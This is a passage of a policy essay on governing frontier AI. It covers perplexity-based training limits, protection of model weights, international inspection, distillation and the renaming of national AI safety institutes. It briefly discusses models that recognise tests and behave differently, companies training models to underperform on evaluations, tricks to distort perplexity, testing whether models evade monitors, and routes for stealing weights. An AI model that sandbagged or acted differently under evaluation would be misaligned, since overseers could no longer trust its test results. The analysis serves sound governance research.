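They suggest using perplexity as the measure, which Pachocki (2026) had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at every point it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The higher the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually follow, the lower its perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. When the probabilities vary across a text, perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean, so probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, whose geometric mean is 1/4, also give a perplexity of 4.

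A lower perplexity score means better prediction, which generally requires the model to have learnt more about whatever the text describes. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

The main weakness of a compute cap is that a company can find a more efficient way to pretrain and get a lower loss without using more chips. A perplexity limit avoids this because the lower loss brings the company closer to the limit. Figures published by OpenAI show why this matters. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

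Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he said he expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but did not know what they would be.

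Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that crossed it. Downes concluded that they were in effect proposing no limits. This is a little harsh, since a published measure gives other people something to set a limit on. But perplexity is poorly suited to limiting AI relative to people, because no score corresponds to human ability and a given score does not show which abilities a model will have.

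Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. A model that treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4 on that word. A model that splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2 predicts the whole word equally well, but its perplexity is 2. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's much closer to the limit. An agency could correct for this by calculating the score per character and testing every model on the same text, which it would have to keep secret so that nobody trained on it.

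### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026) answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss.

Loss does not measure what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

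The other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond. They could, at almost no cost, change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

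The history of OpenAI's models supports the objection about reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the company's published scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of what OpenAI released in that time.

Ivanov tried to measure this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If that also held for closed models, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially if companies under a cap moved their effort to later stages of training.

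Companies could also manipulate their models' perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the absurd example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. Because the model gives no probability to any token containing that letter, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, so it appears very weak even though it could be extremely capable. Anyone would notice this trick, but subtler ones might go undetected.

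Larsen and colleagues also worry that if research continued under the cap, companies would accumulate methods they could not yet use. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the proposal if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would slow development somewhat and governments or companies could add further limits later. That seems right for a first step among companies that broadly want the agreement to work, but it is much less reassuring between governments that expect each other to cheat.

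Kaplan wants to keep loss as one measure among several. According to 凤凰网, he would also track a model's overall capability at the end of training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these measures could work alongside the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November.

### When inspectors have to test the model

Inspectors can check a compute cap without seeing the model. To check a perplexity limit, someone has to run the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which companies with closed models do not normally release. To rule out tricks like the missing Z, Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Kaplan's other measures require ordinary evaluations. To test whether a model can evade a monitor, for example,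 a tester has to give it tasks with a monitor running and see what the monitor misses.

This is largely the work safety testers already do, and an agency that enforced capability limits would need people with the same skills. But while a company that volunteers for a safety test may want to know what is wrong with its model, a company under a capability limit wants a low score and might train the model to do badly on tests. The model might also recognise a test and behave differently without instruction from the company. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating them.

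Testing would not replace the hardware checks either, because a company could submit a weak model and keep a stronger one in another building. Inspectors would have to know about every large training run to be confident that they had tested every model. Baker and colleagues' methods could identify the model each run produced. The agency could then test that model on the computers that both sides guard, and report only whether it was above or below the limit.

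## Protecting model weights as a company, national or international task

Compute caps, waiting periods and capability tests apply to the company that trains a model. They don't constrain someone who steals the model's weights, because the thief doesn't need to train it. Running the stolen copy is also cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and less than half a cent for roughly every 750 words a model processes.

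A government could keep every promise it had made about training and still obtain a forbidden model by stealing its weights. Inspectors who measured its data centres would see chips running an existing model, which most agreements would allow. The owner might not know about the theft, since nothing would be missing. Even if the theft were discovered, an agency could do little about it. The IAEA can ask a state to return nuclear material, but a state that returns a stolen file may have kept other copies.

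Theft of model weights also puts those who obey an agreement at a disadvantage. If a company spends a year making a model safe before deploying it, a thief can use the same model during that year without the precautions. A government that accepts a cap on its own training has more reason to steal, since copying a rival's weights may become its quickest way to get a better model. OpenAI's 2023 proposal touches on this only in the phrase "levels of security", and most later plans for an international body leave it out.

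### How well companies protect their weights

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the RAND report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier companies and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Some are as simple as bribing an employee or plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a computer. RAND defined the five security levels that Belfield uses. Levels 1 and 2 should stop amateurs and most professional opportunists, and level 3 should stop criminals and insiders. Level 4 should stop most operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5.

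The leading companies have probably improved since then, but not enough to keep out a determined state. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at level 3, which Belfield thought no company had reached in 2024. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in 2026 that well-resourced, state-backed attackers can now steal weights and that AI companies cannot prevent it. These assessments are consistent because RAND did not design level 3 to stop states. Anthropic makes a similarly limited claim, quoted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. It considers itself “highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights”, and the attackers it names are organised criminals and corporate spies.

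These assessments are all judgements, made by outsiders or by the companies themselves, and the companies have good reason not to publish the details that would confirm or refute them. Few thefts are known, but that is weak evidence of good protection. RAND knew of one frontier model, or arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly, but many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

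### Companies under national law

In the legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, companies guard their own weights and answer to a national agency. Each large developer would run a security programme covering the weights, the computers that train and run its models, and the access it gives to partners. The programme would have to protect against attacks by outsiders and by the company's own staff. The public would get a general description of it, and the agency could demand the details. Developers would tell the agency what kinds of weakness their break-in tests had found and whether the developers had fixed them. They would report any theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it.

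Anthropic wants protection “scaled to the consequences of compromise” but does not name a security level, so a company and its regulator could disagree about what is required. The proposed civil penalties cover missing evaluations, missing safety frameworks and unreported incidents, but not weak security. An agency that read a company's documentation and found the defences poor might need a further power to make the company improve them.

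IFP recommends that the defence department, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centres such as RAND agree on guidelines for reaching security level 4 or 5. Intelligence agencies could help because they know how states break into computers. IFP also wants the government to build a prototype data centre to that standard, to which companies could move their most sensitive weights in an emergency. RAND estimates that a small version would cost $37–50 million and a larger one $277–345 million. The prototype would run models but not train them, so it would protect the weights only after training.

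The case for starting with national law is strong. A government can already compel the companies on its territory, vet their staff and warn them about attacks, all without telling foreigners how the defences work. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-minded company should not adopt level 5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would overtake it. A national law that imposed the same burden on every company would also prevent any of them from losing ground to a domestic competitor.

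National regulation does nothing about competitors abroad and gives other governments no assurance. An American regulator may be satisfied that Anthropic's weights are secure, but the Chinese government has only the American government's word for it, and the American government knows even less about Chinese laboratories. RAND adds that companies will find it much harder to secure weights in a country whose intelligence services are known to run operations against targets on their own soil. In such a country, the officials who help guard a model may also be the people best placed to steal it.

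### Minimum standards between states

Governments could instead bind one another to a minimum level of protection. The nearest thing so far was a unilateral American rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. It brought model weights under American export controls for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and close allies. The rule also set security conditions for storing such weights overseas. It exempted open-weight models, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one.

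Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

Even if the rule had been in force, it would have done little to prevent theft, because export licences govern deliberate transfers. Only the storage conditions would have made theft harder, and they would have applied only where American export law reached. But the rule showed how a standard might spread without a treaty, since a country that wanted American models in its data centres would have had to protect them as the US government specified.

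The Trump administration later used export law more bluntly. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend the export of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to stop foreign nationals from using them, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the order extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the company suspended access for every customer to be sure of complying. The government's stated concerns included a suspected flaw that might let adversaries bypass the models' protections. The order therefore restricted who could use the models without addressing how well Anthropic protected their weights.

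The United States has since lifted the restrictions, but DW reports that some European lawmakers described its power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to develop its own AI. Other countries have a motive to avoid depending on a standard that one country can impose or withdraw within days.

States could make reciprocal commitments through a convention modelled on the nuclear one, under which each state remains responsible for security on its own territory. Parties would require their developers to reach an agreed RAND security level, make the theft of weights a crime and warn one another when a frontier model is stolen. The duty to warn would be valuable even without the others, because under Anthropic's framework a company reports a theft to its own government, and other countries would hear of it only if that government chose to tell them.

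The comparison with nuclear material fails because the likely thieves are different. Every government loses if terrorists steal plutonium, so every government can sincerely promise to prevent it. The most capable thieves of model weights work for governments that would be asked to sign an agreement against such theft. States could probably agree in good faith on level 3, which is aimed at criminals and insiders. Levels 4 and 5 are defined by attacks that some signatories carry out themselves, and each signatory would be promising to secure its own laboratories while hoping that the others remained vulnerable.

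### Brundage's inspectors

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (June 2025), Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, sketched an international body with a direct role in security. He wrote that the body would need access to chip supply chains so that it knew where the largest data centres were. Its inspectors would check that no chips were going missing and that nobody was sneaking weights out on thumb drives. They would also audit the models at those sites against safety and security standards. To be believed, the body would need expertise, strict procedures and a “highly international staff”.

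Brundage wants such checks because rivals share some fears. Almost nobody wants AI to escape human control or make biological weapons easy to build. If each side knew the others were meeting some basic standards, none would feel forced to abandon caution to keep up. Like Belfield, he points to the concentration of chipmaking, which he thinks makes AI supply chains much easier to monitor than nuclear ones.

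Model weights are protected by equipment and staff that are on site all the time, and an inspector can add only an independent opinion that these are in place. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. Someone could carry them out on a drive that fits in a pocket, or send them over a connection of one gigabit a second in about four and a half hours. An inspector who came once a month could catch the theft only by being there when it happened. If the data centre had hardware that limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, sending the weights over the network would take 23 days, and someone would have a reasonable chance of noticing. RAND includes limits of this kind at level 4, although the experts it consulted disagreed about whether they work and how much they would hamper legitimate use.

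Getting that opinion has its own risks. RAND's list of 38 routes for theft includes access that the organisation itself has approved, as well as bribery and extortion. Its level 4 measures include keeping third parties out. Some of its experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, so a team of ten inspectors would be a large addition.

Inspectors could also leak information other than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 routes for stealing the methods and know-how that make models better. Someone can pass on such an insight in a short conversation or pick it up from a glimpse of a screen, so searching inspectors for drives would not stop them from carrying it out in memory.

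An international staff makes the body Brundage proposes credible, but a security officer would object to it. The American order of June 2026 barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using two of its models. A government that restricted a company's own employees in this way would be unlikely to let a Chinese or Russian inspector examine how the company protects its model weights.

Rivalry also makes it hard to decide who should see the inspectors' findings. Suppose inspectors discover that a laboratory's monitoring system fails for an hour every night. If they tell every member, several intelligence services will learn when to attack, but other states will have no more confidence than before if only the laboratory and its government are told. For this reason, RAND's level 4 treats the details of how an organisation guards its weights as sensitive.

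Brundage sees other limits, although not this one. He thinks inspectors could keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but would find the top hundred much harder. He also thinks states might agree only on rules against the most flagrant risks. He observes that the IAEA's reputation did not prevent war with Iran, even though hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings.

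### Replies to the objections

Any outside evaluator could leak secrets, not only a foreign inspector. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to examine its most capable models, and its framework would forbid them to copy, keep or disclose confidential information. Anyone with access that could be misused would also need security that matches the risk. These rules can work inside one country, where a court can punish an evaluator who breaks them. It is much harder to punish someone who takes a secret home to another country, perhaps with that government's encouragement.

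Better security would also make inspection less dangerous. At RAND's security level 5, even people with approved access could not carry large amounts of data out of the room. An inspector could visit without putting the weights at much risk, though she might still learn how the defences or the model worked. This benefit is mostly theoretical for now, because no company has reached that level.

A third possibility is to report only whether a site passes. That works for a compute cap, where a machine can compare one number with another, but security can't be reduced to a single number. RAND describes its security levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and warns that strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. A site could have every measure on the list and still keep a forgotten copy of the weights on an unprotected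 server. A pass would show that the company had taken security seriously, but a rival state would be unwise to rely on it.

States could also agree on security standards without international inspectors. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns RAND's top security level into 43 controls, based on a catalogue the US government already uses, and aims to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing because companies have to plan those years ahead. Any company or government could adopt the standard without admitting outside inspectors. Trager and colleagues' certifying body could then check that a country had written the standard into law, but other states would still have to trust the national regulator's findings on compliance.

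Peer review falls between these two. The IAEA's advisory missions on nuclear security work much like this. An AI version might let a British team advise an American laboratory, with the host choosing the reviewers and keeping the report. Experienced outsiders often notice problems that the people responsible have stopped seeing, so this would probably improve security among allies. It would prove little to anyone else, because the governments with most reason to worry about each other would never be on the team, and a host with something to hide would not have to invite one.

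The case for making weight protection an international task is weakest between rivals, where independent assurance would matter most. Counting chips is the part of Brundage's design that holds up best, because inspectors can do it without learning how a company protects its weights.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

All three positions assume that a secret model stays out of reach as long as its weights are safe, but open-weight models make that period short by catching up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its general capability index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's index of hacking and other cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests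 from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Lawfare quotes the Chinese company DeepSeek's own estimate for its V4 model.

| Source | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Test scores on 3 December 2026 | 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
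| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests of various abilities | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| Lawfare | DeepSeek's estimate for V4 | 3–6 months |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because some developers train with those tests in mind. A thief could also gain more than a comparison of released models suggests by stealing a model that its developer had not yet released. Even so, perfectly protecting one model's weights probably delays the spread of its abilities by less than a year.

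A delay of that length can still be valuable. IFP expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, and wanted the United States to use the months before then to repair vulnerable software. Defenders can fix many flaws in half a year if they know what is coming. Each new model also brings a new delay, provided that developers keep its weights safe too. Once someone publishes an equally capable model, guarding the older one achieves very little, so it made sense for the 2025 export rule to exempt closed models weaker than the best open-weight one.

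An agreement to slow down would change this calculation. If closed developers paused for a year while open-weight developers carried on at their recent pace, the gap in the table would close before the pause ended. The protected weights would by then be no better than weights anyone could download. Protecting weights can therefore support a slowdown only if the slowdown also binds the companies that publish theirs, several of the best of which are Chinese.

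Banning the publication of model weights would be difficult and might backfire. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering an alternative, people will turn to informal channels and to suppliers that nobody oversees. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. Gomes would rather put controls in the chips that run the models, under a multilateral body comparable to the IAEA. This would also help with stolen weights, because the controls would apply regardless of where the weights came from. But people can run smaller models on ordinary computers, and the older chips already in use have no such controls.

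### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also obtain much of a model's ability without touching its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This requires only the access that companies sell to the public. RAND included distillation among its routes for theft in 2024.

In September 2026 the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, warned about the practice in a joint advisory with the FBI and the national cybersecurity agency. The advisory accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of systematically extracting abilities from American models since late 2024, and lists the models each one targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation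 of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. Moonshot makes Kimi, the open-weight model that came closest to the frontier in Raschka's comparison.

It is uncertain how much distillation has narrowed the US lead over China. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping it could add about seven months to that lead. American companies have an interest in a high figure because it supports their case for government help. But if the estimate is even roughly right, securing the weights without protecting the model's outputs from distillation loses much of the benefit.

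Most of the proposed remedies for distillation attacks would be carried out by companies and national governments. Anthropic wants developers to report attacks to a national agency and to one another. IFP recommends protecting developers from antitrust claims when they share this information, and having CAISI develop common defences with industry. It also recommends tighter controls on chips, because a developer with few chips can train only a small model, which can learn less from a large one.

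An international body would have trouble even establishing whether one developer had distilled another's model. Distillation looks like heavy use by paying customers, and the evidence is in the records of the company that complains. The accused developer's training data would be better evidence. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read that data anyway to enforce a perplexity limit, and the auditors could also check it for answers from another company's model. However, a developer that had trained on such answers would have a strong reason to reword them first.

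## The renaming of national AI safety institutes since 2025

Several plans for an international agency would build on government offices that already test AI models. Belfield expected his agency to grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, Lehane suggested linking the institutes to CAISI, the American institute, and OpenAI's September standards would also build on them. Such an agency would inherit the institutes' staff, methods and loyalties. During 2025 the British and American institutes and the joint network all dropped "safety" from their names. Some critics concluded that governments were giving up on the safety function, which is wrong about Britain but partly right about the United States, where CAISI's official tasks do not mention loss of control and the White House has since taken over some of its role.

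### What the announcements changed

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle still said its work “won't change”, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If Hogarth was right, the new name mostly described work the institute was already doing.

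The press release does not mention misalignment. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. He also told the institute to test open and closed models wherever they came from, and said his department would deal with bias through other programmes.

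The United States followed in June, renaming its institute CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that “censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security”. CAISI would be industry's main contact in government. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified evaluations and focus on “demonstrable risks” such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI with that of adversaries and look for backdoors in foreign systems.

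The statement uses the word "safety" only in the office's old name, and it does not mention misalignment or loss of control. The word "demonstrable" might exclude both, since nobody can fully demonstrate a loss of control before it happens. But researchers can demonstrate in a test that a model deceives its overseers, so CAISI could probably study these risks if its leaders wanted to.

More relevant to an international agency, Lutnick also told CAISI to guard against “burdensome and unnecessary regulation” of American technology by foreign governments, and to help ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards. CAISI can help write common standards under those instructions, but it would be poorly suited to founding a body that binds American companies.

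The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. OpenAI's September list of institutes also included those of Germany and India, which are not members in their own right.

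The network's new name describes a method and omits the purpose. Governments that disagree about whether AI might escape control can still agree on how to score a test. But a network devoted to measurement has no particular duty to say when a result is too dangerous.

### What "security" means in these names

"Security" in the British institute's name mostly means national security, which is much broader than protecting model weights. Most of the work the word describes belongs to the safety function. The British announcement does not mention protecting weights, while the American one calls for guidelines to improve “the security of AI systems”, which could include protecting them. A network of such institutes could therefore have nobody whose main job is to prevent model theft.

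### Whether the institutes still study loss of control

The British institute has continued to research loss of control under its new name, and it recently warned that nobody can prove today's safety methods will work on more powerful systems. It therefore does not appear to have abandoned safety. It is harder to tell how the institute divides its effort, because neither the British nor the American announcement of 2025 included staff or budget figures. The institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments “a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI”. That mission is broad enough to cover both a bioweapons team and an alignment team, so a later minister could shrink either one without having to revise the mission statement.

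CAISI's recent work with the network is harder to classify. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published by NIST, which houses CAISI, says that the network's first points of agreement reflect much of CAISI's own work, including a draft guide to automated tests. Such a guide is equally useful for measuring hacking and deception, so it is weak evidence of which one CAISI is concerned with.

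### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the national cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can repair their systems early.

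Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licence or compulsory approval for new models. It measures only cyber capabilities, so being able to design a pathogen or evade its overseers would not make a model a covered model.

The order requires the three agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, but does not name CAISI. The May draft left the secretary out of the consultation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. That draft also allowed up to 90 days of government access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

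Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that CAISI was told to take down its recent announcement of new agreements to test models while the White House worked on the order. Ilona Cohen, a lawyer in the Obama administration, told Axios that people would ask whether the centre's role was “being reduced or simply redefined”.

Later events suggest that the White House is taking more control of the centre. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September. The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though many people still call it CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the science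 adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff had begun answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

Placing the centre in the White House could give it more influence, because the officials who test models would be close to those who can act on the results. But the president wants American companies to stay ahead of China and has fought some of those companies in court. A foreign institute that received a favourable American test result would have to wonder whether the testers had been free to report a bad one.

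The administration has also created a second form of oversight. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) describes a task force under the director of national intelligence that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies that signed September's voluntary accord are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. The companies would choose their own auditors, so Karpf's objection about who pays the evaluators applies too.

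### OpenAI's blueprint for CAISI

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated the same day, proposes a much stronger CAISI than the order did. It asks Congress to make the centre permanent, fund it and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a model. The developer would make the final decision and publish CAISI's findings with its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

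Under the blueprint, the international network of institutes could also develop, over time, the methods and trust that governments need to judge whether others are applying agreed protections effectively. OpenAI's September plan did not include this task. It is a modest form of verification, though OpenAI did not propose any right of access to go with it.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on each provision of the blueprint, Khan (2026) argues that the blueprint's "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advice. She objects most strongly to the deadline, because models can go on sale once it passes, even if CAISI has been too busy to test them. Suppose the deadline is 60 days and CAISI has enough staff to evaluate two models in that time. If five companies each submit a model in the same week, three could go on sale untested. Khan suggests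 a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

Many of the tests do not exist yet. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop one with the companies it is meant to measure. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and make the final decisions itself. If the network adopts CAISI's methods, the companies' preferences could also shape other countries' rules.

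The blueprint would also have federal law override state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI was ready, companies would temporarily face neither state nor federal rules. She also doubts the need for the certified private assessors that OpenAI wants. With only about five frontier developers, she argues, government staff could do the assessments, probably sooner and more independently.

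Publishing a bad result would still put some pressure on a developer, since customers, insurers and courts could use it. That may be enough for a model that makes fraud easier, but it is much less reassuring for a model that might escape control, because a lawsuit afterwards would not undo the damage.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written three proposals that would go further than OpenAI on this point. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares the three proposals with the order and the blueprint.

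| Plan | Who would test models | Power to stop a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Treasury, NSA and the cybersecurity agency, for cyber capabilities only | None | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, and private assessors it certifies | None | Overridden on frontier safety |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | Yes | Kept |
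| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Yes; every release of an advanced model needs approval | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary | Kept |

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) shows that it had sponsors from both parties in July, but Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined Democrat Lori Trahan's revision. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR is a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does, which suggests that the voluntary order describes current practice poorly.

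The SAFE AI Act would change CAISI most. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The Act would give CAISI explicit authority over loss of control, which its 2025 task list does not include, and much of the power that Amodei's November plan gives to the government.

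The draft has one Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress does not pass the proposals before its term ends in January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. None of the proposals would let CAISI inspect a developer in another country.

### A narrower mission or a safer budget

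Carvao (2025) read the American renaming as a turn away from long-term risks and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the British government for turning its attention to using frontier AI in defence and national security, even though the models have weaknesses that could endanger national security. An institute that helps the armed forces adopt a model may find it awkward to report that the model is unsafe.

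This reading could lead governments to stop working together on the risks they have in common. An AI system that escaped control would harm every country, whereas a cyber weapon may serve one country and threaten another. If the institutes specialise in threats from adversaries, they will have less to discuss with anyone outside their alliances.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the American institute's old mission as continuing under a new name, thanks to support from both parties. An administration hostile to "AI safety" could easily have closed the institute, but it kept the testing agreements and the evaluations for biological and chemical weapons, which are among the most useful things a safety institute does. Khan writes that a draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan implied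 about $100 million a year for CAISI, though she thinks it would still struggle to hire experts whom industry pays far more.

The British evidence fits MacKenzie's view well, because the renamed AI Security Institute still studies loss of control. The American evidence fits it less well, because although CAISI survived its renaming in 2025, the White House gave the most important new testing to the NSA in 2026 and limited it to cyber capabilities. Governments will evidently fund security work, but they may fund work only on threats that their intelligence agencies already understand.

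### What the institutes could share

The institutes can easily share methods and already do. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, completed around a meeting in Seoul. The guidance advises outside evaluators on how to choose tests, bring out a model's full abilities, keep logs and make results comparable. If a Kenyan and a Japanese team both followed it when testing the same model, they could rule out test settings as the cause of any difference in their results. Britain also promised to share its research with allies in a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025).

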